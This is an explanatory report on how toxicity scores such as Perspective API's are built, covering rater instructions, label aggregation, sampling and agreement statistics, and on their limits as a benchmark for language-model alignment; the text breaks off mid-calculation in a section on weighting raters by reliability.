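# Toxicity scores as a measure of language model alignment: how the labels are made, and how they compare with human and legal judgement

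## What a toxicity score is and why language models are graded on it

A toxicity score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a computer program gives a piece of text as an estimate of how readers would take it. A friendly greeting scores near 0 and open abuse near 1. News publishers first used such scores to sort reader comments. Researchers and AI companies later applied the same programs to language models, the systems behind chatbots, both to clean the text that models learn from and to grade the text that they produce. For most of that time one free service supplied the scores: Perspective API, which the Google unit Jigsaw launched in 2017 and will shut down on 31 December 2026. (An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another.)

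The meaning of toxicity depends on the instructions people follow when they judge it. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave ...". Other schemes define toxicity differently. Hate speech is narrower because it attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or an ethnicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that researchers often treat the two as the same. "You are an idiot" is toxic by Jigsaw's definition but is not hate speech, while a courteous essay arguing that members of some religion should lose the vote may be hate speech without rude words. Punishable speech is a third category, which covers speech that meets every element of a criminal offence in a specific jurisdiction.

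### From a comment to a score

Perspective's documentation used "You are an idiot" as an example, according to an extract that a user posted on GitHub. Turning that comment into a number starts with raters, the people who judge texts one by one (many papers call them annotators). Ten raters, typically crowd workers hired online, read the comment without the conversation around it and say whether it is toxic. Suppose eight say yes and two say no.

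The ten answers then have to be combined into a single value for the dataset, called the label. The rule for combining them is called the aggregation. Majority vote gives this comment the label 1, for toxic, while recording the share of raters who said yes gives it 0.8. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) tried both rules in *Ex Machina*, a study of personal attacks among Wikipedia editors. They pointed out that majority vote erases the difference between a comment that all ten raters condemn and one that only six do.

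The labelled comments go into a classifier, a program that learns which features of a text tend to go with which labels and can then score text that no rater has seen. Wulczyn and colleagues' classifier relied on short runs of characters, which probably helped it recognise misspelled insults. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of Perspective that was a neural network trained on 38 million records. A well-trained classifier that learned from shares gives "You are an idiot" a score close to 0.8.

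The score's meaning depends on how the raters' labels are aggregated. As Wulczyn and colleagues explain, a classifier trained on the share of raters who objected to each comment predicts the fraction who would object, while one trained on majority votes predicts the probability that most would. If six raters in ten reliably object to a comment, an ideal classifier of the first type scores it 0.6, and an ideal one of the second type scores it close to 1. Perspective's documentation adopted the first reading, so a score of 0.8 meant that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic, though Hartmann and colleagues dispute that its scores track agreement among raters. Rieder and Skop (2021) note in *The fabrics of machine moderation* that the score does not express severity, which is true on either reading. A crude insult that everybody recognises can therefore score higher than a veiled threat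 that half the readers miss.

Anyone who wants to count toxic texts or act on them must also pick a threshold, the score from which a text counts as toxic. "You are an idiot", which scores exactly 0.8, is toxic with a threshold of 0.7 but not with one of 0.9. A plug-in from the Coral Project, which makes comment software for news sites, rejects comments that score above 0.8 unless the site changes the setting, so by default it would not reject this one.

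### Precision, recall and the base rate

Precision and recall describe a classifier's mistakes at a given threshold. Precision is the share of flagged texts that deserve the flag, and recall is the share of texts deserving a flag that get one. Raising the threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall. Interpreting either one requires knowing the base rate, which is the share of all texts in the collection that deserve a flag.

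In the Wikipedia study, a majority of raters saw a personal attack in 0.9% of a random sample of discussion comments. At a threshold of 0.425, the classifier's precision and recall were both 0.63, and it wrongly flagged 0.34% of the harmless comments. At those rates, 100,000 comments would include about 900 attacks, of which the classifier would catch 567 and miss 333. It would also flag about 337 of the 99,100 harmless comments, so 63% of its 904 flags would be correct.

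Wulczyn and colleagues chose this threshold because it produces about as many false alarms as misses. The share of flagged comments is therefore about right, even though more than a third of the individual flags are wrong. They checked that this held in several subgroups, such as comments grouped by year or by whether the author was logged in. A classifier can be good enough to estimate how much abuse a large collection contains and still be unreliable on individual comments.

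The cancelling depends on the base rate, and a well-behaved language model rarely produces an attack. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of a model's outputs is an attack, and that the classifier has the same error rates as it had on Wikipedia. Among 100,000 outputs, it catches 63 of the 100 attacks and raises 340 false alarms. Precision drops to 16%, and the measured rate of attacks is 0.40%, four times the true rate. If a second model produces half as many attacks, its measured rate is 0.37%. Nearly all of its flagged outputs are false alarms, so halving the number of attacks lowers the measured rate by only 8%.

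### Agreement beyond chance

The calculation above treats the raters' majority judgement as correct, but raters disagree, and the simple percentage of matching labels overstates their agreement when toxicity is rare. Two people who called every Wikipedia comment harmless would agree perfectly without identifying any toxic comments. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. For example, two raters might judge the same 100 comments and each call 10 toxic, with both choosing 5 of the same comments.

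| | Rater B: toxic | Rater B: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: toxic | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater A: not toxic | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They gave the same answer on 5 + 85 = 90 comments, so observed agreement is 0.90. If each had handed out 10 "toxic" verdicts at random, both would have said "toxic" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and "not toxic" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82. Kappa is the agreement achieved above chance, divided by the most that was available above chance:

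κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. If each rater had called 50 comments toxic and the two had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. The same 90% can therefore mean moderate or strong agreement, and readers cannot tell which if a paper reports only the percentage.

The Wikipedia raters reached 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for large groups in which each person rates only some of the texts. Wulczyn and colleagues described that as in line with other crowdsourced studies of abuse. No classifier can match every rater when they disagree this much, so they tested how many raters it took to match theirs. They collected 20 judgements on each of 8,000 comments, used ten as the reference, and measured how well the classifier and smaller panels of the remaining raters predicted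 it. When the task was to rank comments by the share of raters who objected, the classifier's correlation with the reference was 0.66, compared with 0.54 for one rater, 0.65 for a panel of three and 0.68 for a panel of five. The classifier therefore did about as well as the averaged judgements of three crowd workers.

### Perspective API, 2017 to 2026

Jigsaw began in 2010 as Google Ideas and changed its name in 2016. Rieder and Skop trace Perspective to a meeting between Jigsaw's Conversation AI group and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The group concluded that abuse silences people or drives them out of conversations, which is why its definition of toxicity depends on whether a comment would drive readers away. Its work with the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia, produced the study of personal attacks, for which raters labelled about 116,000 comments.

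Jigsaw publicly launched Perspective on 23 February 2017, as Fortune (2017) reported. It was then testing the tool with the New York Times, the Guardian, the Economist and Wikipedia, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017). According to Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, moderators at the New York Times read an average of 11,000 comments a day before publication, so the paper could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments. Perspective let moderators sort the queue by score. By 2021 the service was handling 500 million requests a day at its peak.

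Perspective's makers intended it to assist moderators, and Conversation AI advised against automated moderation because the models made too many errors. Researchers who later used Perspective to score language models mostly dropped human review. When a program scores a hundred thousand machine-written sentences, nobody reads the flagged ones before they count toward the result.

In a 2023 Tech Brew interview, *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, said the team had built Perspective for conversations between people. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had since used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. Vasserman said the standard evaluation technique was to have a model continue the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts, which are meant to provoke toxic text, and then score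 the continuations with Perspective.

Hartmann and colleagues attribute the tool's popularity to practical advantages as much as to quality. It was free, covered 18 languages and returned a single number in about a tenth of a second. Once benchmarks relied on it, researchers who chose another classifier could not compare their results with earlier ones.

They also counted the uptake. A search of three bibliographic databases, with some tracing of citations, yielded 241 papers that use or study Perspective:

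| How the paper used Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a baseline, an existing classifier to test or compare with others | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To study online discourse | 50 |
| To filter training data | 29 |
| As the object of a critique | 18 |

Language models account for 90 of the 241 papers, counting evaluation and filtering together. The true total is probably higher than 241, since the team could not obtain 57 papers that looked relevant. The breakdown by use is less certain than the total, because one author sorted the papers by hand and a language model given the same extracts assigned the same type of use only 80% of the time. Even so, there is little doubt that many papers, 140 by this count, used Perspective as the measuring instrument, and its errors directly affected their findings.

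"As AI capabilities evolve, we are setting our sights on new challenges," Jigsaw wrote in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, explaining why it is ending Perspective. It added that there was now less demand for a standalone tool of this type. Its current projects include using AI to run large civic discussions. Jigsaw offers no help with moving to a replacement, and after the closure nobody will be able to repeat a measurement made with Perspective or score a new model on the same scale. To preserve a fixed reference for comparison, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and published the results. Jigsaw's labels will still have influence after the service ends, because Detoxify, the open classifier that researchers most often use in its place, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions.

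### What a toxicity benchmark is meant to show

A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing systems. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system behave as its developers, its users or society at large would want. Here, an alignment benchmark is a set of prompts and a rule for scoring a model's replies. People take the result as evidence that the model behaves acceptably. A toxicity benchmark scores each reply with a classifier and counts the replies that reach a threshold. If a model continues 1,000 prompts and 40 of the continuations reach the threshold, its toxicity rate is 4%. A developer who brings the rate down to 1% may report that the model is better aligned. The test measures at most one part of alignment, since a model can give dangerous advice in polite language.

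Whether the drop from 4% to 1% means anything depends first on whether the score matches how people judge the same text, and on who those people are. Wulczyn and colleagues knew little about the 4,053 crowd workers who produced the Wikipedia labels, and cautioned that these workers might understand a personal attack differently from Wikipedia's own community.

The second question is whether the score matches what a law or written policy forbids. A developer may need this answer more urgently, because a regulator or court will not judge text by how many readers would have left the discussion. Perspective's raters were never asked to apply a statute. They saw single comments without the surrounding conversation, so they often could not have known who was speaking, to whom, or on what occasion. The classifier trained on their ratings receives no more context than they did.

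## Writing the definition and the instructions for raters

Perspective's raters worked from a one-sentence definition and eight examples. According to Rieder and Skop, the raters placed each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". They also marked whether it was profane, sexually explicit, insulting, threatening or an attack on someone's identity. A classifier trained on such answers can learn only how the raters interpreted the definition. Jigsaw gave the public a different definition from the one the raters read, and the difference changes how many comments count as toxic.

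### "And" in public, "or" in the instructions

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave a discussion. The instructions for raters instead covered any comment that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, or "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion" or keep quiet about what they think. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, a rater could therefore call a comment toxic for its rudeness alone or for its expected effect alone. That effect also had to be only "somewhat likely", which is a lower threshold than in the public definition.

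Suppose that 100 comments include 10 that are both rude and likely to drive someone away, 15 that are only rude, and 5 that are likely to drive someone away but not rude, such as graphic descriptions of an injury. Ten are toxic under the public definition, which requires both properties, and 30 are toxic under the instructions, which require either. An editor who had read only the public definition would conclude that all 30 were likely to drive someone away, when only 15 were.

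The wording also varies between publications. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Jigsaw, defines toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that "would make someone want to leave a conversation". Tech Policy Press' *Examining the use of the words health and toxicity in content moderation* quotes a version with "may make you leave a discussion". Raters would answer these versions differently. A comment with a one-in-ten chance of making a reader leave "may" do so but is not "likely" to. If the definition says "someone" instead of "you", raters also have to guess how strangers would react rather than report their own reaction.

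### Whether toxic comments drive people away

Raters predicted whether a comment would make people leave a discussion, without observing whether anyone did. The prediction assumes that toxic comments drive people away, which Hartmann and colleagues regard as contested. Their main evidence is a field experiment published in 2025 by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, the number of advertisements they saw and the amount of content they consumed. If toxic posts mainly repelled readers, removing them should have had the opposite effect.

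Hartmann and colleagues add that hostility towards an opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares and retweets on Facebook and Twitter, and that toxic conversations on Twitter tended to have larger, wider and deeper trees of replies than other conversations. These correlations are weaker evidence than the experiment because a divisive topic could produce both the hostility and the replies.

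Jigsaw drew its assumption from a different group, the targets of the Gamergate campaign. Its documentation also cited a Pew Research Center survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had once decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. The survey is compatible with the experiment, because a person can scroll through a quarrel for longer than planned and still decide not to join in. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that toxic content makes the average reader leave, but time spent on a feed is weak evidence of whether the people under attack stop speaking.

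Raters can report their own reactions but can only guess at other people's. If a definition of toxicity includes an effect on an audience, someone has to measure that effect separately before the score can count as evidence of it.

### The same comment under different schemes

Raters for other well-known datasets answered different questions. Davidson and colleagues (2017) had crowd workers sort about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, offensive language or neither. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a social group, or humiliates or insults its members. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, note that this definition also relied on the intent raters perceived. HateXplain (Mathew and colleagues, 2021) includes the targeted group and the words on which raters based their decision, as well as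 a verdict. For Social Bias Frames, Sap and colleagues (2020) recorded whether a post was offensive, which group it targeted and what it implied about that group.

TRuST is a more recent dataset that relabels texts from several older ones. *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) includes the full instructions for its raters. Under these instructions, a text is toxic if it falls into any of eight categories: negative stereotyping, hate speech, racism, sexist language, discrimination based on sexual orientation, psychological threat, abusive language and sexual harassment.

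*Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues) contains two sentences that make good test cases. "The fucking train is late again" contains a swear word but attacks nobody. "Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve" is a slogan against gay relationships that contains no rude words. The table applies each scheme's criteria to both sentences. The results are readings of the criteria, not labels from the datasets' raters.

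| Scheme | What raters decide | "The fucking train is late again" | "Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, public definition | Whether it is rude and likely to make someone leave | Not toxic | Toxic if the rater finds it disrespectful and expects someone to leave |
| Jigsaw, rating instructions | Whether it is rude, or somewhat likely to make someone leave | Toxic if the rater finds swearing rude | Toxic on either ground |
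| Davidson and colleagues | Hate speech, offensive language or neither | Offensive or neither | Hate speech if the rater perceives an intent to insult |
| HateXplain | A verdict, the target and the deciding words | No target; the swear word is the only possible evidence | Target: gay people; no single word decides it |
| Social Bias Frames | Offensiveness, the target and the implied claim | No target and no implied claim | Offensive; implies that gay relationships are wrong |
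| TRuST | Whether any of eight categories applies | Toxic by one instruction, not toxic by another | Probably toxic, as discrimination by sexual orientation |

The definition affects which texts raters label toxic, as well as how many. Raters would label the complaint about the train toxic under a definition that gives weight to rude words, but would label the slogan toxic under one based on targets. Two researchers using different definitions could therefore both report a toxicity rate of 5% for the same collection while counting largely different texts.

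The TRuST result for the train comes from a conflict in its instructions. Its category of abusive language covers text containing "inappropriate words such as swear profanity", which includes this sentence. Under a later instruction, raters must choose "non-toxic" whenever a harmless reading is easily available, as it plainly is here. Atil and colleagues themselves object to treating every swear word as toxic. Raters also had to think as a member of the targeted group would, which can conflict with looking for a harmless reading. A gay reader has probably met the slogan as an insult before, while someone looking for innocent interpretations may settle on a religious joke. Testing draft instructions on a few awkward sentences before hiring raters would expose conflicts like these.

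A change of definition can also make a classifier much less accurate. When Atil and colleagues tested Perspective on 982 texts that their own raters had labelled, it was right 50% of the time, even with a threshold of 0.20 chosen to suit the data. Its precision of 0.48 and recall of 0.77 imply that it flagged about three quarters of the toxic texts and about three quarters of the harmless ones, so its flags were almost no help in telling them apart. A small language model that the team trained on TRuST labels was right 79% of the time. The definition explains only part of that gap. The team had also trained the small model on texts of the same kind, whereas Jigsaw built Perspective for human comments, and GPT-3 wrote about 40% of the test texts.

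### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

Raters can report their own opinion of a comment or apply a rule regardless of their opinion. Röttger and colleagues call instructions for the first task descriptive and instructions for the second prescriptive. They argue that dataset creators should choose one of the two, depending on what the labels are for.

They demonstrated the difference by having 60 crowd workers in the UK label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They took the tweets from the dataset of Davidson and colleagues, choosing only those on which the three original raters had split two to one. One group of 20 answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was asked to ignore what other people might think. A second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the same question as the second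 but had only a short definition, which required a post to be abusive and aimed at a protected group or its members.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. In the opinion group, chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, so the observed 73.9% gives a kappa of only 0.20.

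The third group's result is the most useful one for judging toxicity datasets. Its definition was clear, with two conditions that both had to hold, yet its raters agreed with each other no more than the raters who gave their own opinions. The posts that divided raters did not differ systematically between the two groups either. Röttger and colleagues take this to suggest that raters with little guidance fall back on their own views. Jigsaw's one-sentence definition is about as short and much vaguer, although its eight examples may have helped. Jigsaw's raters were probably giving their own opinions too, even though their instructions looked like a rule.

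The absolute figures would be higher on ordinary tweets, since the team chose divisive ones. A kappa of 0.78 also does not show that the labels are correct in any wider sense, because twenty people can apply a bad rule consistently. Detailed guidelines do not guarantee consistency either. TRuST's six student raters had three rounds of training and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 for toxicity. Atil and colleagues list lower values for HateXplain (0.46) and Social Bias Frames (0.51), and a higher one (0.64) for ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups.

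Opinion-seeking instructions suit questions about an audience, such as what share of readers would object to a chatbot's reply. The labels then work like a survey, and the results hold only for the population that the raters represent. Röttger and colleagues estimate that it takes dozens of raters from that population, if not hundreds, to capture the spread of opinion on a single text. Sap and colleagues collected ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. Most datasets have three to five raters per text, which is too few to tell whether half the public dislikes a comment or only a fifth.

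A company that wants to enforce a content policy needs written rules for its raters, because it wants to know whether a text breaks the policy. Written rules also let outsiders see and dispute the standard behind the labels. But they take a lot of work to write. Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower leaked in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave some cases to judgement. Raters also need training and enough time per text to look things up.

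Labels can also come from moderation rules that were not written for training a classifier. Jigsaw trained a second set of Perspective models on 16 million comments that New York Times moderators had accepted or rejected, along with tags giving their reasons. The resulting scores include "incoherent" and "unsubstantial" as well as "inflammatory". Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the paper, told Rieder and Skop that most rejected comments were tagged "inflammatory", and that the staff would have used finer distinctions if they had known what the tags were for. Other news sites later used the general score, which estimates how likely a comment is to be rejected, and so applied the Times's standards to their own readers' comments.

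### Why mixed instructions make disagreement unreadable

Suppose six out of ten raters call a comment toxic. If the raters were giving their opinions, the result is an estimate that about 60% of similar readers would object, and the four dissenting answers are part of the finding. If the raters were applying a rule, either some of them misapplied it or it does not cover the comment. The project's managers should find out which, then retrain the raters or rewrite the rule.

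Under Jigsaw's instructions, the same split could have several explanations. The four raters who didn't call the comment toxic may not have minded it themselves. They may have disliked it but expected other users to stay, required both conditions when other raters required only one, or read carelessly. The ratings don't distinguish between these cases. The average of 0.6 looks like a survey result, but the raters may have been answering different questions. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English datasets of abusive language and found two that didn't clearly fit either approach, including the one by Davidson and colleagues.

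Screening tests can mix the approaches even when the question is consistent. Jigsaw's crowd workers first took a test on examples with "correct" answers. Such a test catches people who click at random, but it also removes attentive people whose views differ from Jigsaw's, so the remaining raters agree more than the public would. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, a study of how raters' identities affect their judgements. Candidates had to get at least 75% of 50 screening questions right, and the recruitment company then chose the highest scorers. The team kept ambiguous examples about the groups under study out of the test to avoid dictating answers to the question it was investigating. A survey of opinion can go further and screen only with texts that have one plausible answer, such as a plain greeting.

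### What raters see besides the comment

Jigsaw's definition depends on what happens in a discussion, yet its raters read each comment alone. TRuST's raters did too, and were told in their instructions that they would have no information about the speaker, the audience or the context. Atil and colleagues accept the drawback that some slights are recognisable only to someone who knows who is talking to whom. Röttger and colleagues asked raters to imagine coming across the post on social media, which at least gives every rater the same imagined setting.

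Raters can also read the exchange around a comment. Under the guidelines in *CTG experiments human evaluation*, written for chatbot research, they read whole threads, meaning a post and any replies. In the controlled experiments of *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, raters judged a higher proportion of texts toxic when they had context. Toxicity rates from datasets with and without context are therefore not comparable, even when the definitions match. Context can make an individual comment seem more or less toxic. "Nice work, genius" becomes an insult beneath a post about a failed exam, while a slur becomes harmless when the comment is quoting it to report it.

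Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) go further in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, arguing that context is part of what toxicity is, so a sentence by itself has no toxicity for raters to find. They define toxicity as a property of an event in which an audience perceives a message as violating relevant norms and experiences stress as a result. Under this definition, a profane insult in Chinese is low in toxicity if the recipient can't read it, whatever the sender intended. A joke that the sender thought flattering can be toxic if the recipient perceives it as a violation.

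Their framework gives each event two numbers between 0 and 1 for each member of the audience: ν for the perceived violation of norms and σ for the stress it causes. A function g combines them into that person's contribution, τ = g(ν, σ). The function must never fall when either number rises, and it must give 0 when either number is 0. Multiplication is one option. The toxicity of the event for the whole audience is then a weighted average:

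T = Σ wₐ τₐ, where wₐ is the weight of audience member a and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose that ten people read "Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve". Nine feel no stress, so each contributes 0. The tenth, a gay man, has ν = 0.9 and σ = 0.8, which gives τ = 0.72. With equal weights, T is 0.072. If he gets half of the total weight because the slogan is aimed at people like him, T is 0.36, five times as high. A rating project that averages its raters equally has chosen equal weights, usually without stating it.

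Under this definition, two men announcing their wedding could count as toxic in a community that considers homosexuality shameful, because the announcement may violate local norms and cause real stress. Berezin and colleagues require designers to declare whose norms they are applying, and they separate the measurement from any decision to remove a post. This makes the moral choice visible, but someone still has to make it, much as anyone writing a rating rule does.

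Practical obstacles are at least as serious. Berezin and colleagues concede that information about the audience, the participants' history, the applicable norms and the stress response may all be unavailable, and that collecting it can require sensitive personal data. Text scraped from the web often lacks the rest of its thread and has no record of how its first readers felt. Berezin and colleagues offer a framework, but they provide no working instrument and do not test the framework on data.

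Even when the thread is available, reading it takes a lot of time. If a rater needs 10 seconds for a comment and another 30 for the messages before it, ten ratings for each of the 116,000 comments in the Wikipedia study would take about 3,200 hours without the thread and 12,900 with it. A quicker compromise is to show only the message to which the comment replies and let raters answer "cannot tell". The share of such answers gives a rough estimate of how often the missing context matters. Allowing this answer also follows the advice of Berezin and colleagues to treat missing evidence as uncertainty, not as evidence of harmlessness.

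Labels based on a whole thread are useful for training only if the classifier will also receive the thread. If raters label "Nice work, genius" as toxic because of the post above it, but the classifier receives only those three words, it learns to associate toxicity with a phrase that is often a compliment. Thread-based labels can still be used to test a classifier that reads single comments, since they show how many of its classifications would change if it had the same context as the raters.

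## Collecting texts and reducing many ratings to one label

Once the instructions are ready, someone has to choose which texts the raters will read and how to combine their answers. Jigsaw made these choices for two large datasets of comments, one from Wikipedia and one from news sites. It released both for public competitions, so its choices also affect Detoxify and other classifiers trained on the data.

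### The Wikipedia comments

Wulczyn and colleagues collected comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles and write to each other. Editors usually delete personal attacks quickly, so the team compared each saved version of a page with the previous one and kept the new text, including comments that were later deleted. After filtering out bots and administrative templates, they had 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015.

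The team drew 37,611 comments at random, but only about 340 were attacks, too few to train a classifier. They then added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around the time of each block. About 17% of these, roughly 13,200, were attacks. To find that many by random sampling, the team would have needed ratings for about 1.5 million comments. Other projects also oversample toxic texts, because raters are expensive and most texts in a random sample are harmless.

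Oversampling makes a classifier look more precise than it is. Attacks make up 11.7% of the combined dataset, 13 times their share of the random sample. At the error rates given earlier, 96% of the classifier's flags would be correct on data with the same share of attacks as the combined dataset, but 63% would be correct on a random sample. Wulczyn and colleagues avoided this by choosing their threshold using only random comments.

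The added comments probably also over-represent obvious abuse, and this bias is harder to correct. They come from users whom administrators blocked, and the team estimated that only about 11% of attacks on Wikipedia in 2015 led to a block within a week. A subtle insult that nobody reported had little chance of entering the dataset unless its author also wrote something cruder.

Wulczyn and colleagues recruited raters through Crowdflower, an online platform for small paid tasks, and removed those who got fewer than 70% of the test questions right. At least ten people rated each comment, because they found that further ratings added little. Robert Munro (2017), who worked at Crowdflower, discusses a critic's observation that 65% of the raters were men and that the group leaned towards non-native speakers of English. The team does not report what the raters earned.

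They had tried several versions of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which raters agreed most. This reduces confusion, but raters would probably agree even more if asked whether a comment contained a swear word. Choosing by agreement can therefore favour a question that is easy to answer over one that captures what the project is meant to measure.

Wulczyn and colleagues published the individual ratings, so anyone can combine them differently. Jigsaw later had 5,000 crowd workers rate about 160,000 Wikipedia comments for toxicity instead of personal attacks. The version Jigsaw released for a competition on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website, gives only the majority's answer for each comment, as a 0 or 1, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software.

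### Civil Comments

Civil Comments was a commenting plug-in that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. When it shut down, its operators put the public comments in an open archive, according to TensorFlow's catalogue, and Jigsaw added toxicity labels. Anyone may reuse the text, and other researchers have since added their own labels, including legal ones.

Borkan and colleagues report that 8% of 1.8 million labelled comments were toxic. With about 144,000 toxic comments, the project had less need to seek them out than the Wikipedia team did. Instead, it sought comments that mentioned identities such as a gender, religion or sexual orientation. Raters marked these mentions in 450,000 comments, some of which the team had preselected with a model so that raters would see identities often. Of the comments that mentioned homosexuality, 28% were toxic, compared with 15%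 of those that mentioned men. Hostility on the news sites may explain much of the difference, but Borkan and colleagues also name the selection of texts as a possible source of bias.

Between 3 and 10 people rated each comment, except for some that thousands rated, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. Almost 9,000 raters took part. Borkan and colleagues do not state how much the raters were paid.

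The label is the share of raters who called the comment toxic, but one of the four options on the raters' scale was "Hard to Say". Suppose that four of ten raters choose "Toxic", two choose "Hard to Say" and four choose "Not Toxic". If "Hard to Say" counts as "Not Toxic", the share is 0.4. If those two answers are left out, the share is 4 out of 8, or 0.5, and the comment is labelled toxic at a threshold of 0.5. A project that offers an "unsure" option therefore has to publish how it counts those answers.

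The number of raters also matters, because with three raters the share can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and a single person can move a comment across the threshold. Many users of the dataset discard the shares anyway. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), for example, converted the shares for 448,000 comments into majority labels.

### What keyword sampling does to a dataset

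A cheaper way to find toxic texts is to search for words on a list. Suppose a site has 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are hateful. A search for slurs returns 400 of the hateful posts, along with 1,600 harmless ones in which people quote the slurs or use them among friends. The resulting dataset has 2,000 posts, of which 20% are hateful, compared with 1% on the whole site.

The other 600 hateful posts are missing because they contain no listed word. "Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve" would be one of them. A classifier that caught all 400 hateful posts in the dataset but none of the others would have a measured recall of 100% and a true recall of 40%. Testing on more posts from the same search would not reveal the difference.

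Selection can also make a group's name look like a sign of toxicity. In TRuST, Atil and colleagues found that 75% of the texts about Black people were toxic, compared with 33% of those about Native Americans. These percentages partly reflect what the collectors of TRuST's source datasets were looking for, so they are poor evidence of how people usually write about either group.

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, collected comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and used predictive models to estimate whether each one mentioned an identity group and how hateful it was. They sorted the comments into five bins and oversampled the bins likely to contain hate speech, along with one likely to contain replies to hate speech or support for a group. Every comment had some chance of selection, whatever words it contained.

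This lets researchers correct for the oversampling when they estimate how common hate speech is. A comment that had ten times the usual chance of selection counts for one tenth as much. Weighting cannot correct a keyword sample, because a post with no listed word had no chance of selection.

### Combining the ratings

Majority vote makes sense if each text has one right answer that raters occasionally miss. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Adding raters does not help if they all make the same mistake, such as missing a slur that none of them knows.

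The share of raters who object to a text is like an opinion survey result. It can be used without assuming that the text has a correct label, but it is imprecise when the panel is small. If 4 out of 10 randomly chosen readers object, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion of all readers who would object runs from about 17% to 69%.

Shares can still be better training data than majority labels. The scores from Wulczyn and colleagues' best neural network had a correlation of 0.68 with the actual share of objecting raters when it was trained on shares, and 0.59 when it was trained on majority labels. Training on shares also made it slightly better at predicting the majority's answer, probably because shares show how close each vote was.

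Neither rule records who objected. Suppose that ten raters, five from group A and five from group B, read two comments:

| | Group A: "toxic" | Group B: "toxic" | Share | Label at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.4 | Not toxic |
| Comment 2 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | Not toxic |

Comment 1 offends most raters in group A and none in group B, while Comment 2 divides both groups in the same way. Both comments get the same share of toxic ratings and the same label, so the labels don't show that the groups disagreed about Comment 1. A company that used these labels to test a chatbot would treat Comment 1 as acceptable even though 80% of the raters in group A objected to it.

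The result also depends on who is recruited. If the panel had eight people from group A and two from group B, with the same tendencies, the expected share for Comment 1 would be 0.64 and its label would probably be "toxic". Munro suggests recombining the Wikipedia ratings with equal numbers of men and women for each comment. That would correct for an unbalanced panel, but the average would still hide any disagreement between men and women. Other methods keep every rating instead of averaging.

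### Weighting raters by their estimated reliability

A project can give more weight to reliable raters, even without an answer key. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method developed for medical records, where several observers may record different answers about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. The method estimates how often each observer makes each kind of error.

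DawidSkene, a program from the crowdsourcing company Toloka, alternates between two steps, according to its documentation. It first uses the raters' answers and estimated error rates to estimate the probability that each possible label is the true one. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. The program can start from the majority's answers and repeat the steps until the estimates stabilize.

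For example, suppose the method has estimated that one rater flags 90% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones, while two careless raters flag 60% and 40%. The first rater calls a comment toxic and the other two disagree. If half of all comments are toxic, the odds that this one is toxic are:

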